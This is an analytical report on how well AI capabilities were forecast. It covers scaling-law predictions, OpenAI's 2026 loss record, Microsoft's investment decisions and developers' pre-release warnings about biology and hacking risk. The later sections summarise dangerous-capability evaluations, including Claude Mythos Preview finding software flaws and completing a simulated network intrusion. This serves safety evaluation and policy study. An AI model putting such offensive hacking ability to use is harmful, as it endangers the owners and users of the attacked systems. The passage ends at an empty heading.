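Since GPT-4, researchers have mostly tried to predict scores in two steps. They forecast the probability that a model will assign to the right answers, then use a second curve to convert that probability into accuracy. Meta did this in 2024 for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. It extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute to forecast the model's score on a set of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. Meta fitted the second curve using finished models from its previous generation as well as its small test runs.

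Shorter extrapolations have been accurate for some tasks and poor for others. In one test, researchers used a series of small models to predict how models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would score on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The small models together used about 1% as much compute as the larger ones. The forecasts came within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, where scores also fluctuated between neighbouring points in a single training run.

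Forecasts tend to be more accurate for average scores across many tasks than for scores on single tasks. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI checked how well past trends would have predicted the performance of later models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score on a group of difficult tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Lourie and colleagues likewise found that only 18 of 46 tasks followed a smooth, predictable trend. A researcher who reports a successful forecast for one benchmark may therefore have picked a predictable one.

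Some newer methods drop the fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a neural network on records of past training runs and used it to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. The average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a standard curve. However, the network uses results from the early part of the run it is predicting, whereas OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecasts without any partial results. This makes the method more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

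A developer can predict loss well if the training recipe stays the same, and can often predict the average of many scores. Forecasts of a single ability work best when smaller models already show some of that ability.

### OpenAI's loss record of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released the losses, which it calls log-perplexities, of its main models since GPT-3.5. It measured them on code from its own codebase, using base models, which have finished the main stage of training but not the refinement that follows. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards.

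overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column of this table converts each loss into the probability that a model typically gives to the right next word or piece of a word.

| Loss | What OpenAI links to it | Typical probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
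| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, still expected | About 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain examined the record for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

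Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In the invented example, each tenfold increase in compute brought 80% of the previous gain. If compute grows by the same factor every year and the recipe stays the same, loss must fall ever more slowly. If loss falls faster instead, then compute grew faster than before, the recipe improved, or the measurement is wrong. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the first two explanations.

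In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up the main stage of training for about two years, then fixed its training problems, applied its accumulated improvements and used computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. gw presents the account as the default explanation rather than established fact. If it is right, much of the 2026 drop was a delayed gain, and extending the new slope into 2027 would be a mistake.

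Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and it gives gw's account some support. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so the shapes of their curves are comparable but the heights are not.

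Some doubts concern the measurement itself. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* for 19 models whose parameters are public. Losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together closely enough that the choice of text made little difference to the results, though OpenAI's models could be different.

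According to Techkoll, two measures of overall ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks into one score) and METR's own index, show no break in early 2026 similar to the acceleration in loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. That skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes.

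Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from something other than lower loss. A forecaster in 2023 who predicted OpenAI's future loss perfectly would have expected disappointing progress over those years.

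Ivanov estimated that, among the 19 models, ability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress that loss does not capture was about half as fast as overall progress, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

Loss remains useful for the narrower purpose it has served since 2017. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the main stage of training. But he adds that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows.

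The 2026 record also links losses to abilities only after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in response to OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts are a near exception, but they tied coding to compute rather than to loss. No one is known to have predicted before 2026 that groundbreaking mathematics would begin at a loss of about 0.76.

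One of Pachocki's two predictions of this kind is that further transformative capabilities should appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI can check when it reaches that range, but Pachocki did not name a particular ability. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate since February 2026, but almost three years at the earlier rate.

The other forecast is that AI "could conceivably" bring an avalanche of fundamental advances, like the one in mathematics, in the main stage of training as soon as 2027. This forecast is still open. A large further fall in loss for the same compute would support it, but there is no threshold for what counts as an avalanche. Since the forecast is only that one is conceivable, an uneventful 2027 would not refute it.

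## Investments that depended on scaling

A company has to pay for computing before it knows whether a larger model will be far more capable, so its spending is evidence of what it expected. The best-documented case is Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 paper. Lawsuits, chiefly *Musk v. Altman*, have since made Microsoft's internal emails and memos public, so outsiders can compare what its executives wrote at the time with what they said in court in 2026.

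Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its charitable purpose, and accused Microsoft of helping them. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late (The American Lawyer, 2026), so the verdict did not settle why Microsoft had invested. GeekWire, a Seattle news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that the latest batch is a partial record, selected to support Musk's case.

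### How much belief an investment requires

Investors can reasonably back a project that will probably fail if the return on success is large enough. If an investment returns R times the stake when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, it breaks even on average when the chance of success is 1/R. In January 2023 Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI, according to GeekWire. That is about seven times the stake, so Microsoft needed about a 14% chance of success to break even. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. OpenAI's first outside investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so they needed only a 1% chance of the full return to break even, ignoring the years they might wait for it.

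A payment therefore shows that the investor thought the chance of success and the possible return together justified it. The emails are needed to work out what Microsoft expected of language models.

### Microsoft's refusal in 2017

Microsoft had supported OpenAI since 2016, when it agreed to supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. An internal presentation from that August listed benefits including a reputation for leadership in AI and publicity for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over three years, but OpenAI was on course to use up the allowance in half that time, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*.

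In 2017 Elon Musk called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to ask for a further discount on computing for OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2. Nadella agreed, according to a court document quoted by PC Gamer. OpenAI's program won its one-on-one match that August. Sam Altman then asked Microsoft to back a version for teams of five, telling Nadella it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". This version would need computing worth about $300 million at list prices.

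Jason Zander, who ran Azure, calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million and called it a "non-starter". According to Windows Central, he wrote that it would make sense only if it brought in at least $500 million in extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't earn more efficiently. Altman then proposed a partnership with Microsoft's Xbox games business. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not cover the $35–50 million in computing that OpenAI still wanted, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

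Microsoft's executives were still discussing the company's relationship with OpenAI in January 2018. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) reports that Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft's own teams were, but couldn't tell what research it was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough either.

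Nobody in these emails was turning down a language model, so they don't show a failure to foresee GPT-3. Shum described OpenAI's two main projects as games and robots that learn by observation. GPT-1 did not appear until that June, and even Sutskever had recently expected the next advances to come from AI agents competing with one another. Scott and Shum were right about Musk's claim, since OpenAI's Dota team did beat the world champions in April 2019, but AGI did not follow.

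They may still have undervalued the organisation. Zander came closest to seeing this. His worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, then produce "some big new innovation" and share it with Amazon. He argued that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would create nothing of unique value to its cloud provider. This argument did not require him to predict which project would succeed.

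### OpenAI's request for billions

On 11 March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI (2019) set up a company that could take money from investors but capped their returns. It explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power as well as new algorithms, and that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". OpenAI, which then had about 100 employees, expected to need billions of dollars in the coming years for computing, staff and supercomputers.

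OpenAI made this forecast publicly before Microsoft invested, and it was right about the cost, since Microsoft alone later committed $13 billion. But in the statement, OpenAI didn't name an ability that the money would buy or single out language models. It listed breakthroughs in reinforcement learning, robotics and language together.

OpenAI also needed the money to keep up with its rivals. Fortune (2019) explained that many corporate laboratories did not pay market rates for computing because they belonged to companies with large cloud businesses. In emails that OpenAI published, Musk had insisted that it raise "billions" to be relevant beside Google (Fortune, 2024). Even after the Microsoft deal, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) described $1 billion as petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need.

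### Scott's email and the board memo

On 12 June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, though most of its four pages are blacked out. Scott said he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

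Scott's main example was Google's BERT, which came out in 2018. Microsoft had the design of the larger version, with 340 million parameters, but needed about six months to train its own because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Scott saw the results in Google Search, which had risen by 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail, whose suggestions for finishing a sentence were getting "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

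Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this". That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. In their memo, which GeekWire describes from the trial exhibits, they argued that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead. They wrote that Microsoft could build a programme without OpenAI, but that gaps in experience and talent would make that "time-consuming and risky". Scott also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what it needed to build.

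Gates disagreed. Nadella later testified that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own". Hood was sceptical about the cap on returns, pointing out that it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling computing to OpenAI than from the capped return.

The companies announced the deal in July. Microsoft got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to provide its cloud computing. Within six months they had built their first AI supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

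### What changed between 2018 and 2019

Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest because they found OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. If so, they made a technical judgement before GPT-3. However, he testified years later, after the investment had proved very profitable, and as chief executive of a company on trial. Comparing the documents from before and after Microsoft changed its mind is a better test of his account.

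| Possible motive | August 2017 to January 2018 | June and July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping OpenAI from Amazon | Scott and Zander both worried about it | The deal gave Microsoft exclusive cloud rights |
| A demanding cloud customer | Zander thought the scale would push Azure to improve | A key part of the case to the board |
| Fear of Google | Not a prominent concern | The main theme of Scott's email |
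| Belief in language models | Not discussed | Scott cited the effects of BERT on Google's products |
| Access to OpenAI's work | Nadella complained that Microsoft learned nothing from it | The deal included a licence |

Microsoft already feared Amazon and wanted a demanding customer when it refused Altman, so those motives alone can't explain why it changed its mind. Better terms explain part of the change. The 2017 proposal was mostly a discount, whereas in 2019 Microsoft got a share of the profits, access to the technology and a veto over major decisions. But Altman had also offered to share technology in the Xbox proposal, and that hadn't been enough.

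Google's success with language models was new, and so was Microsoft's difficulty in copying it. Scott's email therefore supports part of Nadella's account. By June 2019 Scott believed that large language models were valuable and that building them depended on infrastructure. But Google's model, BERT, was already improving its products, so Scott was responding to a gain he could measure. That takes less foresight than predicting what a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2 would do.

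In the unredacted part of the email, Scott does not mention GPT-2 or compare OpenAI's approach with others, though he may do so in the redacted passages. For now, Nadella's more specific claim, that he and Scott preferred the GPT line of research, depends on his own testimony. The claim is plausible because OpenAI had announced GPT-2 four months earlier, but Microsoft could have made the same investment just to catch up with Google.

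TechCentral.ie reported during the trial that Musk's lawyers planned to argue that Microsoft invested only once a profit seemed possible. That may be true, but Microsoft could still have shown foresight, because expecting a profit from an unproven laboratory is a forecast.

The size of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI is weak evidence that Microsoft foresaw a jump in AI capability. The investment was less than 1% of Microsoft's revenue, which was about $126 billion in the year to June 2019. Some of the money would also return to Microsoft as sales, because OpenAI had to buy its computing from the company.

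### The larger bets that followed

Microsoft's commitments grew as OpenAI produced results.

| Date | Microsoft's decision | OpenAI's best-known recent result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Supply $60 million of computing for $10 million | None yet |
| August 2017 to January 2018 | Decline to subsidise about $300 million of computing | One-on-one Dota |
| July 2019 | Invest $1 billion | GPT-2 |
| March 2021 | Invest up to $2 billion more | GPT-3 |
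| January 2023 | Invest $10 billion more | ChatGPT |

Microsoft was less reactive than the last row suggests, because Nadella was already preparing to invest the $10 billion in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. In an internal email that month, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in 1981, and Microsoft went on to become the more valuable company. Nadella was therefore worried that OpenAI would become so successful that Microsoft would end up as the junior partner.

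Microsoft's later investment is better evidence of belief in large language models than its first $1 billion. The email is dated, the sum was ten times larger, and Microsoft gave up computing it needed. Nadella testified that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. He called the decision a "one-way door". By then, however, GPT-3 had been out for almost two years, so such belief was less unusual.

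Microsoft also wanted proof that the technology would sell. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in notes from 2022 that the goal staff mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach that figure to justify the next investment.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Nadella said in court that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". The risk was real, but many companies take risks that do not work out, so taking the risk does not by itself explain the success.

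### Organisations that had the same evidence and spent less

OpenAI's posts about GPT-2 and its March 2019 statement about needing billions were public, but no other large company made a comparable investment in OpenAI that year. OpenAI had already named the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation among its investors, so Nadella overstated the case when he testified that no one else was willing to fund it. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was also on Microsoft's board. Scott testified that he learned of Hoffman's investment over dinner with Altman in 2018, and that it resolved his doubt about whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans.

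Amazon had the earliest opportunity. OpenAI listed Amazon's cloud business as a donor when it launched in 2015, and at first did its research on Amazon's machines. In 2016 Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult over contract terms, especially marketing commitments, and that its service was not very good technically. Amazon lost OpenAI's business before any GPT model existed, so the loss is weak evidence of Amazon's views on scaling. Amazon later became a major investor in Anthropic.

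Google had more reason than most companies to believe in language models, since its researchers had invented the Transformer and built BERT. It also rented OpenAI the computing power for its Dota 2 system. Google was spending heavily on AI but did not concentrate its resources on one very large text generator. Gwern argued in 2020 that Google's laboratories did not believe in scaling. Another explanation is that Google was ahead and had less to gain from a gamble than Microsoft, which was behind Google in AI and Amazon in cloud computing.

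Gates had access to Scott's reasoning and still preferred in-house work. He may have doubted language models, or he may have accepted Scott's view of them but disliked depending on another company. Nadella shared the concern about dependence, testifying that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core technology. An organisation's refusal to invest is therefore weak evidence that it failed to foresee the technology's importance.

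### Anthropic's first funding

Amodei and his colleagues also bet on scaling when they left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic. He has since explained that they believed in scaling but thought it would not be enough to make models safe. They gave up posts at the laboratory that had just built GPT-3, which supports his claim that they were sincere. But the dispute over power and credit might have driven them out even if they had believed less strongly in scaling.

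Anthropic's first funding announcement, in May 2021, gives some evidence of its founders' expectations at the time. The company raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems" that would be steerable, interpretable and robust (Anthropic 2021). It listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among its team's earlier research. The founders clearly expected to need large models, but they were making the case a year after GPT-3, to investors who could already see its results. The announcement contains no forecast of what larger models would be able to do.

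Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's next funding round in 2022, according to the company. The stake later became very valuable. But FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried the following year of defrauding its customers. He may therefore have been risking other people's money, which would make the investment much weaker evidence of what he believed.

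### Anthropic's commitments in 2026

By late 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it had to disclose its spending plans. It had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments continuing until 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

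Anthropic's $895 billion in AI commitments is a far bigger bet, relative to the size of the company, than Microsoft made in 2019. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the total, which leaves about $682 billion firm.

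Yet Anthropic could have made these commitments without expecting another capability jump. EconoTimes reports projected spending of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters of such growth would bring it to about $147 billion a year. The company would still have other costs, but a forecast that customers will keep buying more of what it already sells explains much of the spending.

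Lower prices are another reason to sign long contracts. Anthropic told investors that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, and it blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on this difference. Long contracts would therefore appeal even to managers with no particular expectations about the next model's abilities.

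Anthropic's rivals are also spending on this scale. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. A company that spends much less than its competitors risks having too little capacity to serve its customers or train its next model, so it may need to match their spending even if it doubts the returns will justify the cost.

An investment is weaker evidence of private foresight if the company would probably have made it anyway. Suppose that in 2019 a company with unusual insight into scaling had a 60% chance of making an investment like Microsoft's, and a company without it had a 10% chance (invented numbers). An observer who initially gave the company a 50% chance of having the insight should raise that to 86% after seeing the investment. If the chances of investing are 95% and 80% in 2026, the observer should raise the estimate only to 54%. Microsoft's refusal 18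 months earlier and Gates's objection are reasons to think that the investment was far from automatic in 2019.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as a business plan centered on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. That expectation is much more specific than continued sales growth, and investors will be able to compare it with what happens.

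## Developers' warnings before release, 2025–2026

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it had not defined how capable a model must be to be too dangerous to publish. By 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had written down such thresholds and promised stronger safeguards for models that reached them. A warning that a coming model may cross a threshold is easier to check than the GPT-2 warning, but the company that gives the warning usually also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

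The main warnings differ in what the developer had already tested.

| Date | Warning | Models already tested | First model it applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic's next model may need stronger safeguards | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's coming models will reach "High" in biology | o3, and probably models still in training | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
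| December 2025 | Any new OpenAI model could reach "High" in hacking | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill is too dangerous for general release | Claude Mythos Preview | The same model |
| August 2026 | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is "Critical" in hacking | Astra | The same model, released in September 2026 |

The first three warnings are at least partly forecasts. In the last two, the companies were reporting tests of models they had already built.

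### The biology warnings of 2025

Anthropic's safety policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its parameters harder to steal. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic judged in February 2025 that the model was still far enough from the danger thresholds to need only ASL-2 safeguards. But in trials, the model had given volunteers some help with stand-ins for weapons-related tasks. Anthropic therefore saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

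Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 in May. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had started preparing these safeguards before any model needed them. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold for ASL-3, though it had not established that the model had done so.

Anthropic's warning came before the release and gave a reason, but it would have been hard to refute because a "substantial probability" that a model "may" need safeguards is compatible with almost any outcome. Anthropic also made the decision that appeared to confirm the forecast. It based the warning on tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it may also have seen early results from Opus 4.

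On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability. It defines a High model as one that could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. Its o3 model was still below that level.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer for its user, 29 days after the warning. It treated the model as High capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI was very probably already testing the model when it gave the warning, since it wrote in the same post that it ran safety tests during training to get early snapshots of a model's abilities. It was therefore probably predicting less far ahead than its wording suggests.

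Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that several companies were giving similar warnings and that Anthropic had already activated its new precautions.

### The trial with 153 novices

OpenAI admitted that its biology assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. One assumption is that a model that answers biology questions well will also help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

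Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a set of tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for steps in producing a virus.

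Four people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

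Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) had predicted success rates of 27% with chatbots and 12% without. They greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, but the trial's results don't rule out the 2.25-fold increase they expected from chatbots.

Chatbots may have helped modestly on other measures. With chatbots, 69% of people succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After pooling the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

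The trial is a reasonable test of whether chatbots available in mid-2025 made beginners much better at particular laboratory tasks. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, the first model released under ASL-3, with its safety filters off. GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI treated as High, came out about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants had much less time with it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the models that OpenAI had warned of in June.

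The trial also did not test whether a chatbot could help someone complete a whole weapons project, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one process. It did not test whether chatbots help experts or people with basic relevant training, the group in OpenAI's definition. People more skilled at using chatbots might have benefited more, since participants had only four hours of instruction in using them and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image.

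Anthropic and OpenAI correctly forecast that they would soon need stronger safeguards. It is much less clear whether the models had the feared ability. Hong and colleagues found that high scores on biology benchmarks can overstate how useful a model is to beginners.

### The cyber warning of December 2025

OpenAI gave a similar warning about hacking on 10 December 2025. Its evidence came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

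OpenAI expected its models' cybersecurity capabilities to keep improving and said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels". A model at this level can either create working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions with real-world effects. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

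This warning was closer to a true forecast than the June one because OpenAI gave the scores it was extrapolating from, so outsiders could judge the reasoning. But OpenAI was planning for a possibility rather than predicting it, and could have said it was only being careful if the next three models had all fallen short of High.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tracked the same trend by measuring the length of hacking tasks that models could complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. By May, new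 models had exceeded even the faster projection. OpenAI was therefore right about the direction, but AISI had underestimated the speed despite having good data.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations. This restriction is the closest successor to OpenAI's decision about GPT-2. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It argued that similar models would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders needed time to fix their software first. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

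Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. Logan Graham, who leads the company's testing for such dangers, said Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). He said feedback from a smaller group of early users had led the company to decide against it.

Anthropic had been using the model internally for six weeks before announcing it. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that early signs during training had suggested very strong general abilities. These signs worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before releasing it widely to staff, on 24 February. It found the leap in hacking ability through testing. Interpreting the early signs may have required some foresight, but they appeared after training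 had begun, and Anthropic disclosed them only once it knew the results.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* compares the decision with OpenAI's over GPT-2. In his view, OpenAI acted out of general caution because it did not know what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific danger. The evidence was stronger in 2026. OpenAI could show convincing fake articles but no one misusing them, while Anthropic could point to software flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

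Anthropic also had more control over its model than OpenAI had over GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI was deciding whether to publish GPT-2's parameters, which it could not have taken back. Anthropic provides its models as an online service, so it can add filters or cut off a user. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders about two months before the public could use a comparable model, and even then the safeguards kept the public from using its full hacking ability.

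The announcement contained one forecast, that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported in May that OpenAI's next model had reached a similar level in AISI's tests. This supports the forecast that other developers would catch up, but not the more worrying part, that less careful developers would too.

### How far Mythos exceeded the trend

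Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, much as critics had suspected OpenAI in 2019. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each of two skills that Anthropic had described together.

Exploitation means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure this skill and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending that trend would have predicted a model with this level of skill in about November 2026.

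The second skill is finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for finding flaws, so the rise may reflect more searching rather than the model's skill. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

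Some of the disagreement came from testing different versions. GPT-5.5 was about as good as an early version of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI found that the version partners received in April was much stronger.

Within weeks of the announcement, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an independent measurement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation included a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

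Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was consistent with the existing trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because Epoch AI compared models by date without adjusting for size. If Mowshowitz is right, someone who believed in scaling could have predicted a large gain, but they would have needed to know that Anthropic was about to train a much larger model, which only its staff knew.

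### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

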